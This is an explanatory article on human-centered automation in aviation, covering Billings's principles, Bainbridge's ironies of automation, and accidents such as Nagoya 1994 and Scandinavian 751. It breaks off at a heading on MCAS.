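# Human-centered automation in aviation, from Billings's principles to joint cognitive systems and learned automation

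## What was cockpit automation doing by 1990, and why did it worry people?

Human-centered automation means designing automated systems to cooperate with human operators, who remain responsible for managing and directing them. Its best-known statement in aviation came from Charles Billings of NASA's Ames Research Center. His *Human-Centered Aircraft Automation* (1991) addressed cockpit designers, airlines and pilots.

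All of these groups were already familiar with automatic devices. Hiram Maxim patented a device for stabilizing aircraft in 1891, before anyone had made a powered flight, and Wiley Post flew around the world alone in 1933 with an autopilot steadying the aircraft in pitch, roll and yaw. The new development in the 1980s was the digital computer. According to Billings, an airliner in 1990 might carry well over a hundred computers and microprocessors, which together could handle most of a flight from takeoff until the aircraft slowed on the runway.

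### One descent, from cruise to landing

Three systems did most of the automated work in the cockpit. An autopilot moves the control surfaces on the wings and tail, including the elevators, which pitch the nose up or down. An autothrottle sets engine thrust. A flight management system is a computer that stores the route, a navigation database and a model of the aircraft's performance. It uses them to calculate where the aircraft should be and how fast it should fly.

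When all three systems are engaged in cruise, the flight management system supplies the target track, altitude and speed, based on the route the pilots typed in before departure. The autopilot moves the elevators to hold the altitude, and the autothrottle adjusts thrust to hold the speed, while the pilots watch.

To descend, the pilots set a lower altitude. In one common kind of descent, the autothrottle reduces the engines to idle and the autopilot takes over speed control, using the elevators to lower the nose to speed up or raise it to slow down. Flight Safety Foundation's *FSF ALAR Briefing Note 1.2* (2000) lists how the autothrottle and autopilot are paired and points out that human pilots also use either thrust or pitch to control speed, depending on the task.

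Partway down, an air traffic controller needs more room between two aircraft and orders a new heading and a lower speed. Retyping the route would take too long, so a pilot sets both with knobs at the top of the instrument panel. The pilot now sets the targets, but the automation still moves the controls. If the pilot also sets a rate of descent, the elevators hold that rate and the autothrottle goes back to controlling speed. Near the airport, the autopilot follows two radio beams, one marking the runway's centerline and the other the slope down to it. The pilot then either disconnects the automation and lands by hand or, with the right equipment, lets the autopilot land.

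Each of these arrangements is a mode, a setting that determines how the automation interprets inputs and which targets it tries to hold or reach. The same aircraft, with the same systems switched on, can behave quite differently in different modes. If a crew climbs in a mode that holds a chosen rate of climb, and the engines cannot supply enough thrust for that rate, the autopilot keeps raising the nose while the aircraft loses speed. A mode that holds airspeed would reduce the rate of climb instead. Billings described an Aeromexico DC-10 that stalled at high altitude after leaving Frankfurt because its pilots were confused about which mode they were in. They recovered and reached their destination with severely damaged elevators.

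The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, went further by using fly-by-wire control. In older airliners, the pilot's controls moved the control surfaces through mechanical or hydraulic connections. In the A320, the controls send electrical signals to computers, which command the surfaces even when the pilot is flying by hand. This allows envelope protection, in which the computers keep the aircraft within set limits, such as those on bank and pitch.

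### From controller to manager, and from three crew to two

Billings described this as a move along a continuum from control to management. A pilot who flies by hand corrects the aircraft's attitude from moment to moment. With an autopilot, the pilot selects headings and altitudes, and with a flight management system, the pilot sets goals and supervises. Management takes less manual work, but the pilot has more to know and keep track of. The flight management system on the McDonnell Douglas MD-11, a long-range jet introduced in 1990, had about 50 different screen pages, which the pilot reached through a keypad between the seats. Billings thought that aircraft of this generation were often easier to control than to manage.

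He also reported that automation seemed to reduce workload in cruise, when pilots already had little to do, and increase it in climbs and descents near airports, when controllers change their instructions and pilots have to reprogram the computer. He thought designers might have automated the wrong tasks, or automated the right ones with poor interfaces, but the available data usually did not show which.

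Cockpit automation also reduced the size of the crew. Better radios had already replaced the radio operator, and automatic navigation had replaced the navigator. The flight engineer, who ran the electrical, hydraulic, fuel and air systems from a third seat, was next. Pilots' unions strongly opposed this change. United Airlines flew its Boeing 737s, which were designed for two pilots, with three crew members until 1981, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*, and Eastern Air Lines at one point agreed to keep the third seat in the 757.

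President Reagan appointed a task force on the dispute in March 1981, after a deal with the Air Line Pilots Association had averted a walkout, as The Christian Science Monitor's *For the record (4)* (1981) reported. The union argued that a third crew member added a margin of safety when workload was high and could help look for other aircraft. It also held that automated systems were less reliable than their makers claimed and often added work. Manufacturers and airlines replied that a third person with little to do would be bored and might distract the other two. McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981), in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, sided with the manufacturers. They found two-pilot operation safe for the new DC-9-80 and potentially safe for the Boeing 757 and 767 and the Airbus A310.

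McLucas and colleagues had decent evidence. Two-pilot jets had flown in the United States since the mid-1960s and made 42 percent of scheduled passenger departures in 1980, a year with no fatal accidents in more than four million such flights. But this record came from older two-pilot jets, so it was only a limited guide to the computerized cockpits to come. They called the method for dividing tasks between technology and humans the "fundamental question" underneath the argument about crew size, but they did not settle it. They also judged that the pilot's role in the DC-9-80 was unchanged from earlier models. Billings disagreed ten years later, arguing that automation had changed the pilot's tasks, whether or not it had made them lighter.

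### Fewer accidents, and a new kind

Billings reported that accident rates in US air transport stayed level or fell during the first ten years of highly automated two-pilot airliners, and nobody could show that the new cockpits had made flying more dangerous. One automatic device, the ground proximity warning system, was a clear success. It sounds an alarm when an aircraft gets too close to terrain, and after Congress required it, accidents in which crews flew mechanically sound aircraft into the ground declined sharply.

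Against this he set a "new class" of mishaps, which came from the interaction between crew and automation. His cases differ a good deal from one another:

- At Detroit (a Northwest MD-82) and Dallas (a Delta 727), crews apparently did not check that they had configured the aircraft for takeoff, and the automatic warning that should have caught the omission failed or was out of action.
- An Indian Airlines A320 crashed on approach to Bangalore with its automation working as designed, in a mode unsuited to that stage of the flight.
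- A China Airlines 747 lost power in one engine over the Pacific in 1985. The autopilot compensated until it had no more control to give, and the aircraft went into a dive from which the pilots recovered.

He saw a wider pattern in the Detroit and Dallas accidents, and incident reports supported it. Manufacturers had installed certain alarms as backups, but after years of reliable service, crews had come to treat them as the primary safeguard.

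Billings's list of cases cannot show how common such events were, and most of the aircraft on it were not especially modern; the 727 dates from the 1960s. The best figure comes from a later Flight Safety Foundation task force, which studied 76 approach and landing accidents and serious incidents from 1984 to 1997. It judged poor crew interaction with automatic flight systems to be a causal factor in 20 percent of them. Each event had several causal factors, so this does not mean that automation caused a fifth of them, but the problem was not rare. Billings was also concerned about the growth of air travel. Forecasters expected 75 percent more passengers by the end of the century, and with that much more flying, a constant accident rate would mean more crashes.

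### Two early warnings

People had always argued for automation by pointing to human error. The Flight Safety Foundation (1990) reported that roughly 70 percent of jet accidents had crew-related causes, so replacing the crew's work with machinery seemed to be the solution. Earl Wiener, a human factors researcher at the University of Miami, and Renwick Curry of NASA had disputed that inference a decade earlier in *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980). They argued that the question was no longer whether a function could be automated but whether it should be, and that cockpits might already have passed the best level of automation.

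They thought airlines had good reasons to automate. Microprocessors had become cheap, some automatic devices had clearly saved lives, and fuel was getting expensive. At one major carrier, a 3 percent saving in jet fuel could have raised profits by 23 percent. But they objected that automation shifts human error elsewhere and sometimes creates it. Their most striking case is a Swift Aire Nord 262, a small twin-propeller airliner that took off from Los Angeles in March 1979. It had a device that sensed when an engine lost power and turned that engine's propeller blades edge-on to the air to cut drag. The device was meant to keep a hurried crew from shutting down the wrong engine. A hose in the sensing mechanism broke, the device acted on the healthy right engine, and the crew then shut down the left one. The aircraft ditched in the Pacific, and people died.

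Wiener and Curry also drew an often overlooked distinction between automating control, which leaves the human monitoring the computer, and automating monitoring, which has the computer monitor the human. A ground proximity warning, for example, automates monitoring. The two can vary independently, so a person can consistently want more automatic monitoring without wanting more automatic control.

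They acknowledged that much of their evidence was anecdotal. Some of the incident reports were too brief to show whether the equipment had failed or the crew had set it up wrongly. They had no accident to cite as evidence of lost flying skill, but they had testimony from people who trained pilots. One manager had doubled the en-route training of good copilots moving to the older Boeing 707 after as little as eight or nine months on the highly automated L-1011. They asked designers to take the behavioral effects seriously and watch for symptoms, but did not call for a halt to automation.

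Three years later, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave reasons to expect these symptoms. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about industrial plants but takes some examples from the flight deck. It starts with a designer who regards the operator as unreliable and tries to eliminate the operator. But designers make errors too, and they can automate only what they know how to automate. The operator is left with the remaining tasks, an arbitrary collection to which the designer may have given little thought.

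In practice, the tasks left to people are monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires manual skill, which decays without use, especially the fine sense of how much to do and when. It also requires knowledge of how the process behaves, which people retain by using that knowledge. Finally, it requires a picture of the current state of the process, which takes time to build. Operators running a plant by hand would come in 15 to 30 minutes early to build it. A person who has only been monitoring has too little of all three. Yet people usually have to take over when something is wrong, which calls for someone more skilled than average.

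She saw similar problems with monitoring. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm is broken. More fundamentally, the computer is used because it decides faster and on more variables than a person can, so no person can check its decisions in real time. The operator can judge at most whether the results look acceptable. Automatic control can even hide a developing fault by correcting for it until no correction is left, so she wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Two years after she published, automatic control hid a fault in very nearly this way on the China Airlines 747.

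Her last irony is that the better the automation, the less often an operator has to step in, and so the more training the operator may need to be ready. She reported a worry that the first automated plants relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would not have those skills.

This is an argument more than a body of data, and Bainbridge did not take it as a case against automating. When a failure leaves only seconds to respond, she wanted a reliable automatic response whatever it cost. She cited a cockpit simulator experiment in which performance was better with an autopilot, and took this as a sign that automation helps most when the workload is high. But she rejected the usual method of dividing the work, the "Fitts list", which gives each task to whichever of human or machine is better at it. This method leaves out how the two will work together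 and how the human's skill and motivation will survive on the remaining tasks.

### The airlines' complaint

By the end of the 1980s, the airlines were worried too. In 1989 the Air Transport Association, which represented the US airlines, published a national plan for improving safety through human factors, and listed aircraft automation first. As Billings quotes it, the plan said that in the 1970s and early 1980s the industry had thought it should automate as much as possible, hoping to reduce pilots' workload and improve safety. Many of the benefits had been achieved, but accidents and incidents had cast doubt on the assumption that the most automation available was always appropriate. The airlines' fundamental concern was "the lack of a scientifically based philosophy of automation", one that would describe when the machine should do a task and when the pilot should.

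Researchers had been saying something similar for years. *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019) recounts that in 1976 the British ergonomist Elwyn Edwards complained of unclear philosophies about the partnership between human and machine, and of a tendency to automate wherever possible, whether or not it was desirable. By now the customers were saying it too, and Billings wrote his 1991 report largely in reply. Designers needed grounds for deciding which tasks to give the machine. Technical feasibility set no limit on automation, and estimates of fuel savings didn't cover what the pilot would have left to do. Comparing the abilities of human and machine one task at a time left out the effect on a person who gets only the leftover tasks.

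## What do Billings's principles say?

The airlines had asked for a philosophy that would settle which tasks belong to the machine. Billings started with the person who answers for the flight. He assumed that a human operator would go on bearing the ultimate responsibility for its safety. From this he drew one axiom, that the human operator must be in command, and six corollaries:

- To command effectively, the pilot must be involved in the operation, either by flying or by managing the people and machines that do.
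- To be involved, the pilot must be informed about the state and progress of the flight.
- The pilot must be able to monitor the automation, because it can fail.
- The automation must therefore be predictable, because a pilot recognizes a failure by comparing what the automation does with what it normally does.
- The automation must also monitor the pilot, because people fail too.
- Pilots, controllers and automated systems must each know what the others intend, because it is hard to check an action without knowing its purpose.

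Some lines in Billings's list follow from earlier ones, as its proof-like form suggests, but others depend on law, a moral judgment or facts about people and machines.

### How well the chain holds

Billings's principles start from the pilot's legal responsibility. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aviation in the United States, and Pilotfriend's *Section 5. Pilot/Controller Roles and Responsibilities* reproduces the relevant text from one of its manuals. The pilot in command is "directly responsible" for the safe operation of the aircraft and is the "final authority" on it, and may deviate from the flight rules in an emergency. This gives the pilot permission to decide, but the aircraft might not carry out the decision. Moving from responsibility to command requires the normative principle that a person who answers for a result ought to have the power to determine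 it. Billings saw no real dispute about that principle, but he did see one about whether future systems would leave pilots the authority they needed.

He also had an empirical argument for the axiom that does not depend on the law. Computers fail in unpredictable ways, and aircraft break in ways that no designer foresaw. In 1989 the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 failed catastrophically in cruise, and the aircraft lost all three hydraulic systems that powered its flight controls. The crew still got it to Sioux City, Iowa, where it crashed while landing, and 185 of the 296 people aboard survived. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents, concluded from later simulations that a successful landing had been impossible, and said the crew had exceeded reasonable expectations. Billings thought that people are good at picking signals out of noise, reasoning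 under uncertainty and forming abstractions, and that no computer of the time could replace them when something unexpected happened.

Sioux City is a good example, but a selected one. Billings did not compare the accidents that pilots prevented with the many they helped to cause. That comparison would have been hard to make, because there may be no record when a pilot prevents an accident.

The claim that pilots must be involved to command effectively is also empirical, and Billings offered it as a belief drawn from accidents. He thought the crew of the China Airlines 747 that dived over the Pacific had been too remote from what their autopilot was doing. The NTSB's finding differed slightly, blaming the captain's preoccupation with the failed engine as well as his reliance on the autopilot. In 1972, the crew of an Eastern Air Lines L-1011 near Miami were so absorbed in a suspected landing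 gear fault that they did not notice the aircraft descending into the Everglades. Involvement helps only if it keeps attention on the flight path. Billings partly allowed for this when he wrote that details must not preoccupy the pilot. He also warned designers against inventing tasks just to keep pilots busy, because pilots would resent such tasks and find ways around them.

The principle that involvement requires information is hard to dispute, but it does not specify how much information pilots need. Experiments had found that pilots want any information that might be relevant, even when it adds to their workload, so designers cannot determine the right amount by asking them.

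If monitoring means comparing behavior with an expectation, it almost necessarily requires predictable automation. Billings held that pilots should know the whole range of behavior that the design allows and treat anything outside it as a fault. The automation also has to look predictable. For example, some high-performance aircraft climbed so fast toward a selected altitude that pilots doubted the autopilot would level off in time. They intervened to slow the climb, which canceled the function that would have leveled the aircraft.

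Pilots sometimes rely on automation they have good reason to distrust. In 1984, a Scandinavian Airlines DC-10 landed at New York with an autothrottle that had been unreliable for about a month and had failed to reduce speed on the previous leg. The crew relied on it anyway, and the aircraft crossed the runway threshold 50 knots too fast and ended up in the water.

The requirement that automation monitor the pilot rests on the premise that people make errors. It does not follow from the axiom and is in tension with it. On at least two occasions, pilots of twin-engine airliners shut off the fuel to both engines shortly after takeoff, thinking they were operating the electronic engine controls. A computer that prompted the pilot to confirm such an action would leave the decision with the pilot, but one that blocked the action would take away part of the pilot's command. This kind of monitoring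 also misses some failures because, as Billings pointed out, a computer cannot distinguish a pilot who has decided to do nothing from one who has forgotten to act.

Billings had some data for the last corollary, on intent. In one study of in-flight emergencies, handling the emergency led to a further problem in about a third of cases, most often involving other aircraft. Billings thought better communication of intent would have prevented some of these problems, but he acknowledged the reports could not prove it.

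### From manual control to autonomy

The axiom leaves open how much the pilot should do by hand. Billings divided his continuum from control to management into seven levels:

- **Direct manual control:** the pilot flies without automatic help.
- **Assisted manual control:** the pilot flies with aids such as a flight director, a display that shows which way to steer.
- **Shared control:** computers reshape the pilot's inputs, as in the A320.
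- **Management by delegation:** the pilot chooses a heading, altitude, speed or track, and the autopilot follows it.
- **Management by consent:** the automation works toward goals the pilot has set, but acts only after the pilot agrees to each new phase of flight or critical procedure.
- **Management by exception:** the automation carries out the whole flight unless the pilot objects.
- **Autonomous operation:** the automation follows its designers' instructions and needs no attention from the pilot.

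No airliner of 1991 was entirely at either end of the scale, and pilots often worked at several levels at once, for example by setting thrust by hand while the autopilot steered. Some individual devices were already autonomous, such as the yaw dampers that jets had long carried, which counter unwanted swings of the nose without any action by the pilot.

Billings's principles apply to machines that people are supposed to command, which for him included aircraft flown by remote control. A fully autonomous aircraft is not human-centered by his definition, because the human has no critical role in it once the design is finished. The principles therefore offer no basis for deciding whether to build one.

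Within that range, Billings was attracted to management by consent. The A320 would not begin a programmed descent from cruise until a pilot enabled it, and he knew of no earlier example of such management in aircraft automation. The choice between consent and exception matters most when the pilot's attention has wandered. Under management by exception, the aircraft starts down anyway, perhaps on a path that nobody has checked. If consent is required, it stays at its cruising altitude. That is also a mistake if it should be descending, but it may bring the pilot back into the operation.

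Billings insisted that the pilot's consent be informed. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep pilots from giving it without much thought, and he asked for research on the problem. This gap is serious because a pilot who approves every request by habit is no more involved than one who never objects.

### The attributes, and where they conflict

Billings also listed the qualities that human-centered automation should have. He arranged ten of them in pairs, following a suggestion by Delmar Fadden of Boeing that more of one quality may mean less of another.

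| Quality | Its partner |
|---|---|
| **Accountability:** it can explain its actions to the pilot | **Subordination:** it does not take command, except in situations defined in advance |
| **Predictability:** it behaves as pilots expect | **Adaptability:** its behavior can change with circumstances and pilots' needs |
| **Comprehensibility:** pilots can understand it | **Flexibility:** it suits pilots of differing skill and a range of conditions |
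| **Dependability:** it does what pilots order and nothing they have forbidden | **Informativeness:** it keeps pilots informed |
| **Error resistance:** it makes errors hard to commit | **Error tolerance:** it catches errors or limits the harm they do |

An eleventh quality, simplicity, is not paired with another. Billings did not count it as a necessary attribute, though he said he could well have. He observed that a system may not need automating if it is simple enough.

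The clearest conflict is between predictability and adaptability. Extra operating modes give pilots more freedom but also make it easier to lose track of which one is in use. In a 1976 incident, the crew of a wide-body aircraft landed without noticing that the autopilot was still engaged, in a mode that let them steer through it using the normal controls. The aircraft seemed to hang just above the runway, its nose rose to 14 degrees, and its tail struck the ground. Some airlines later had this mode disabled on new aircraft. Billings applied the same reasoning to artificial intelligence when he wrote that decision-making systems should probably not be adaptable.

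The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) gave adaptability more weight. It recommended considering letting users adjust how much the automation does, as a way to regulate workload, reduce complacency and preserve manual skills. Users who make the adjustment themselves should at least know about it, although the 1976 crew had lost track of their own autopilot.

Flexibility and comprehensibility conflict for much the same reason. Billings cited military studies in which pilots of advanced strike aircraft rarely used more than a few of the attack modes, and became very proficient with those. He inferred that airline pilots might not need to master every option, provided they could do the job in both normal and abnormal conditions. But manufacturers have to serve pilots with widely differing experience, and some may rely on an option that others don't need.

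Dependability and informativeness conflict in alarms. A more sensitive collision warning catches more real threats but also produces more false alarms, and after enough of these, pilots stop trusting it. Designers can try to avoid this trade-off with more elaborate software, but Billings thought the added complexity made the system less reliable.

Billings used "accountability" to mean that automation should be able to explain its actions, not that the machine should take the blame. When hardware fails on the MD-11, its computers reconfigure the affected system at once, and pilots can look at a diagram afterward to see what was done. A later explanation is enough for a failed fuel pump, but a pilot who has seconds to avoid another aircraft cannot first study the reasons for a maneuver. In that case, either the explanation has to come early or the pilot has to know the rules beforehand. Collision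 avoidance systems give an early explanation by pointing out nearby traffic before they advise a maneuver.

Billings saw no conflict between error resistance and error tolerance, and wanted as much of both as possible. For the other principles, his rough rule was that designers who have to compromise should err on the side of keeping the human in the loop. He did not claim that this rule would settle particular designs, so he wanted pilots of differing ability to test the whole system in flight or in a simulator, even though such tests are expensive and usually come late, when the manufacturer is under pressure to deliver.

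### One guideline at work: a reroute by data link

Billings turned the principles into several dozen guidelines. One is that future flight management systems must not be able to remove the pilot from command. He was thinking of data link, which sends a controller's instructions to the aircraft as digital messages instead of speech. Such a message could go straight into the flight management computer, and the aircraft could then change course without a pilot deciding to.

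Suppose a ground computer predicts a conflict between two aircraft, and the controller sends one of them a new route. Under the guideline, the flight management system first shows the pilots the consequences of accepting it. The map might show the new track beside the old one, with the weather along it, and the computer might estimate the fuel remaining on arrival. The pilots see that the new track passes close to a storm at the assigned altitude. They should not have to accept or reject the clearance as a whole, so they keep the route and ask for a higher altitude. The controller agrees and sends a revised message. The flight management system puts the new route into effect only after the pilots consent.

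Pilots already had the right to ask for a different clearance. Under the FAA's *Section 4. ATC Clearances and Aircraft Separation*, a pilot who does so is expected to cooperate in avoiding disruption to other traffic. Billings was concerned that an automated exchange might formally preserve this right but make it awkward to use.

The procedure applies most of the corollaries. The display informs the pilots, the request for consent involves them, and each side learns through the negotiation what the other wants. Billings noticed that a MITRE Corporation plan for automating air traffic control described how aircraft would send their intentions to the ground, but not how the ground would send its intentions to aircraft. He also wanted computers to check the humans' work. Software could flag an implausible entry, such as a waypoint at a western longitude between two eastern ones, and the link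 could send back the route in the aircraft's computer so that the ground could compare it with the clearance.

Pilot consent has limits here. The pilots can judge the storm and the fuel, but they may not see enough of the surrounding traffic to know whether the new route resolves the conflict. On a busy descent with many messages, they may press "accept" without considering the change. Consent also depends on the display showing the consequences correctly. Billings did not think software alone would solve these problems. He wanted pilots and airlines to negotiate with the designers of the air traffic system before anyone built it, because the changes could shift who holds command.

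### What changed in 1996 and 1997

In *Human-Centered Aviation Automation*, Billings (1996) traced many incidents and a few serious accidents to four properties of the automation. Complexity means it has more functions and modes than a pilot can easily keep in mind. Coupling means a change in one part of the system affects another, sometimes in ways the pilot does not expect. Autonomy means the automation acts without an immediate instruction. Opacity means it gives the pilot too little feedback about what it is doing.

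Several of these properties seem to have contributed to the Bangalore crash of 1990. The A320 was approaching the runway in a descent mode that would keep the engines at idle until the crew switched off both pilots' flight directors. The pilot flying switched off his own and said so, but the check captain replied that his was still on. By then the aircraft was 25 knots below its proper approach speed. The crew began to recover at about 140 feet, and an automatic protection also commanded more thrust, but the engines could not build up power in time.

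In this case, a display was coupled to the engines, a connection few people would expect. The system was only partly opaque, because text on the instrument panel showed the active mode. Billings thought the underlying problem was that pilots did not understand how the parts of the system interacted.

The four properties make the original principles easier to apply. A designer can claim to have met the requirement that "the pilot must be informed" by adding another display. Asking where the automation is opaque, or which of its parts affect each other, is more useful because the answers identify particular features to change.

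The remedy also changed somewhat. The 1991 report described automation as a tool or resource, though it already mentioned cooperation. The 1996 report put more emphasis on communication and coordination between people and machines across a distributed system. Billings's book *Aviation Automation* (1997) revised and expanded the earlier reports, and predicted similar problems in air traffic management as it became more fully automated.

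Billings's first report dealt with air traffic control only where it affected the aircraft, but his later work treated it as a subject in its own right. In *Human-centred automation for ATM* (2014), Sidney Dekker, who had worked on Billings's book as his research assistant, shows that the principles carry over from pilots to controllers. He argues that controllers are responsible for keeping aircraft apart, so they must remain in command of the traffic, and the same corollaries follow. The National Academies also took up Billings's definition of human-centered automation in a report on air traffic control.

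The principles were harder to satisfy in air traffic control than in the cockpit. In the 1990s, planners were enthusiastic about "Free Flight", under which aircraft would fly less regular routes. Dekker recalls that researchers and policymakers accepted that controllers would not be able to detect every conflict and would have to rely on automation to do it. A pilot can usually fly by hand if the autopilot fails, but a controller could not take over from a failed conflict detector when the traffic was too irregular for a person to follow. Billings had foreseen this type of problem in 1991, when he wrote that automation must not load the system beyond what people could manage if the automation failed.

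### Responsibility without power

Free Flight also exposed a weakness in the principles' starting point. The law can hold people responsible even if they have no real power over the outcome, so a pilot who is responsible is not necessarily in command.

There is good evidence that people can remain responsible for actions they no longer control. Data & Society's *Praise the Machine! Punish the Human!* examined the legal history of autopilots and cruise control and found that attention stayed on human responsibility even as machines took over more of the action. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett Calls for Team Autonomy to Safeguard Global Airspace* reports Pritchett as saying that US rules make the pilot in command responsible for the flight however much of it is automated, even if that pilot is on the ground. Aviation Today (2002) predicted that controllers would also remain liable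 for accidents after their work had shifted from directing traffic to supervising equipment, because liability depends on the duties that the law assigns.

As Dekker recalls it, Billings replied that nobody can be held responsible for something over which they lack full authority. This is false as a description of the law, but Billings must have meant it as a moral claim, since he was complaining that controllers would be held responsible in the end. As a moral claim, it is a strong argument against leaving people to take the blame for what they cannot control.

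But we could satisfy it either by giving the pilot or controller more power, as Billings wanted, or by moving the responsibility to whoever has the power, such as the airline or the manufacturer. Blanks, Cook and colleagues argue in *Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control* that the traditional responsibilities of pilots and operators need re-examining as automation increases. If the law moved responsibility away from the pilot, the moral argument would no longer support the pilot's command. Billings would then have to rely on his other argument, that people cope better than machines with unforeseen situations.

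## How have pilots and automation fought over control?

A pilot can be fully responsible for an aircraft and still lack the authority to make it descend. This happened at Nagoya, Japan, on April 26, 1994, when a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 pitched up, stalled and crashed beside the runway, killing 264 of the 271 people aboard. Investigators found no malfunction that contributed to the crash. For about half a minute, the first officer and the autopilot had been making opposing control inputs, and neither pilot seems to have understood this.

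### Nagoya, step by step

Two parts of an airliner's tail control its pitch. The elevators hinge on the rear edge of the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, and on the A300 the whole stabilizer also pivots. Pilots use the elevators for immediate corrections. The stabilizer moves more slowly and trims the aircraft, so nobody has to keep holding the elevators away from neutral. It is also much more powerful than the elevators. It has about three times their area, counting the elevators themselves, and each degree of movement has considerably more effect.

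The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the official Japanese account, reconstructs the last 100 seconds from the flight recorders. The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go lever, which starts a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. The go lever sits just below the thrust lever's knob, and pilots operate it with their fingers in the same direction as they pull the thrust lever back. Thrust rose, the flight director switched to go-around mode, and the aircraft leveled off above its proper descent path. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage it.

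Thirteen seconds after the slip, one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The commission could not establish which pilot did it, and thought the crew may have wanted help getting back to the descent path. Go-around mode was still active, so the autopilots engaged in that mode and commanded a climb. The first officer was already pushing the control wheel forward to descend, and he kept pushing, as the captain told him to.

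The A300's design allowed this. To protect against a malfunctioning autopilot, it let a pilot who pushed hard enough disconnect the autopilot's actuator from the elevators. However, the autopilot stayed engaged and kept control of the stabilizer. While the first officer held the elevators nose-down, the autopilot moved the stabilizer from 5.3 to 12.3 degrees nose-up, close to its limit, in about 18 seconds. The cockpit recorder picked up a sound three times that was probably the trim switch on the control wheel. The switch would normally have moved the stabilizer back, but it had no effect while the autopilot was engaged.

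For a while the two inputs roughly canceled out. The first officer had also reduced thrust, and the aircraft began to descend toward the correct path. The captain pointed out twice more that go-around mode was still on. Pressing the landing mode button could not turn it off, because the crew first had to select other vertical and lateral modes. The commission inferred that they had tried only the landing mode button.

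At about 700 feet the first officer disconnected the autopilots. This ended their commands but left the stabilizer where it was, and two seconds later he told the captain that he still could not push the nose down. The aircraft was slowing and its angle to the oncoming air was increasing, so an automatic protection against stalling, called alpha floor, increased the thrust. With the stabilizer so far out of position, the extra thrust, which usually helps an aircraft close to a stall, pitched the nose up further.

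The captain took over at about 500 feet, pushed the wheel fully forward and reduced thrust, but the aircraft began to climb. Eight seconds later he gave up on landing and applied full thrust, which raised the nose again. He used the trim switch only in short bursts, and the commission concluded that he did not know the state of the stabilizer. The nose rose to more than 52 degrees above the horizon, the speed fell below 80 knots, and the aircraft stalled and dropped from about 1,700 feet.

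No alarm warned the pilots of the conflict. An indicator and two trim wheels on the center pedestal showed the stabilizer's position, but they were not always in the pilots' field of view, and the cockpit was dark. Airbus had designed an audible signal for stabilizer movement in both manual and automatic flight. British regulators asked Airbus to make it sound less often during automatic landings, and in response Airbus removed it whenever the autopilot was in command.

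### Three earlier incidents and a fix in waiting

Airbus had known about this type of conflict for nine years. In March 1985 an A300-600 went badly out of trim after its autopilot changed to a mode that holds altitude. The same thing happened to an A300 at Helsinki in January 1989 and an A310 at Moscow in February 1991, both after a change to go-around mode. The commission found that in all three cases the crew had moved the control wheel against the autopilot and then had to deal with a rapidly changing attitude before they understood what was happening.

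The Interflug crew at Moscow came close to disaster. In a letter to the FAA four months after Nagoya, the NTSB (1994) described three severe pitch-ups. The aircraft slowed almost to stalling speed at the top of each. The first carried it above 1,500 feet, where the autopilot disconnected. But the crew did not know the stabilizer's position and went through two more pitch-ups before regaining control. The NTSB had also heard of, but not yet confirmed, a similar event on an Eastern Airlines A300 near Atlanta in 1987.

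After the 1985 incident, Airbus designed a modification that disconnected the autopilot when a pilot applied more than 15 kilograms of force to the control wheel in pitch. The French authority approved it in 1988. The aircraft that crashed at Nagoya had this modification from the factory, but it did not work in go-around mode or in the last part of an automatic landing. In June 1993 Airbus offered a second modification, which extended the disconnect to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Nagoya pilots struggled with the autopilot between about 1,040 and 700 feet. The commission concluded that the second modification would have disconnected the autopilots and kept the aircraft from going so far out of trim.

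Airbus had classed this modification as "recommended", and China Airlines judged that it was not urgent. The airline decided to have each flight control computer modified when it next needed repair, but none broke down in the ten months before the accident. The repair shop in Singapore did not start doing the work until December 1993. After the crash, the airline finished modifying its fleet in a little over four months. The commission attributed much of the delay to Airbus, which had not clearly explained the reasons for the change, and criticized the French authority for not ordering the change promptly.

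Even the second modification left a gap below 400 feet. Airbus argued that pilots would make only slight corrections that close to the ground. The NTSB worried that the stabilizer could still reach its limit before landing. It asked the FAA to require that sufficient pilot input disconnect the autopilot at any altitude and in any mode, and that pilots get a noticeable signal whenever the stabilizer moves.

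### Scandinavian 751: the throttles that kept advancing

The conflict on Scandinavian Airlines flight 751 was over engine thrust. The aircraft, a McDonnell Douglas MD-81, took off from Stockholm on December 27, 1991 with clear ice on its wings. The ice broke off, entered both engines and damaged their fan blades. About 25 seconds into the flight, the right engine began to surge, meaning the airflow through its compressor repeatedly and violently reversed. Pilots can normally stop a surge by reducing thrust enough.

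At that moment, however, a function called Automatic Thrust Restoration (ATR) began to increase it. The Board of Accident Investigation's *Air Traffic Accident on 27 December 1991 at Gottrora, AB county* (1993), the official Swedish report, attributes the function to some airlines' practice of reducing thrust after takeoff to limit noise. If an engine failed then, ATR would restore thrust on the other one. It detected a failure by comparing the engines, and activated when their fan speeds differed by at least 7 percent and their pressure ratios, a measure of thrust, differed by at least 0.25. The first surge produced differences of 19.4 percent and 0.286.

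The autothrottle then started to move the thrust levers toward go-around thrust, a target that rose as the aircraft climbed. It always moved both levers together, so the surging engine received more fuel too. The captain pulled the right lever back by about 10 percent of its travel. But the autothrottle had already advanced it by about 7 percent, so it ended up only about 3 percent below its original setting. When he let go, the lever started moving forward again.

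The left engine also began to surge. Both engines failed within two seconds of each other, 78 seconds after the pilot had raised the nose for takeoff. The captain glided down to a field, where the fuselage broke into three pieces. All 129 people aboard survived. The board could not say whether a full 10 percent reduction from the original setting would have stopped the first surges, but it concluded that both engines would probably have kept running with the right one at sufficiently reduced thrust and the left at its original thrust.

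The pilots could have disconnected the autothrottle with a switch on either lever, but nobody at the airline knew that ATR existed. It had no warning light of its own, so a pilot could detect it only from a changed abbreviation on one display, a different lit button on another panel, and the movement of the levers.

### MCAS: an override that restarted the automation

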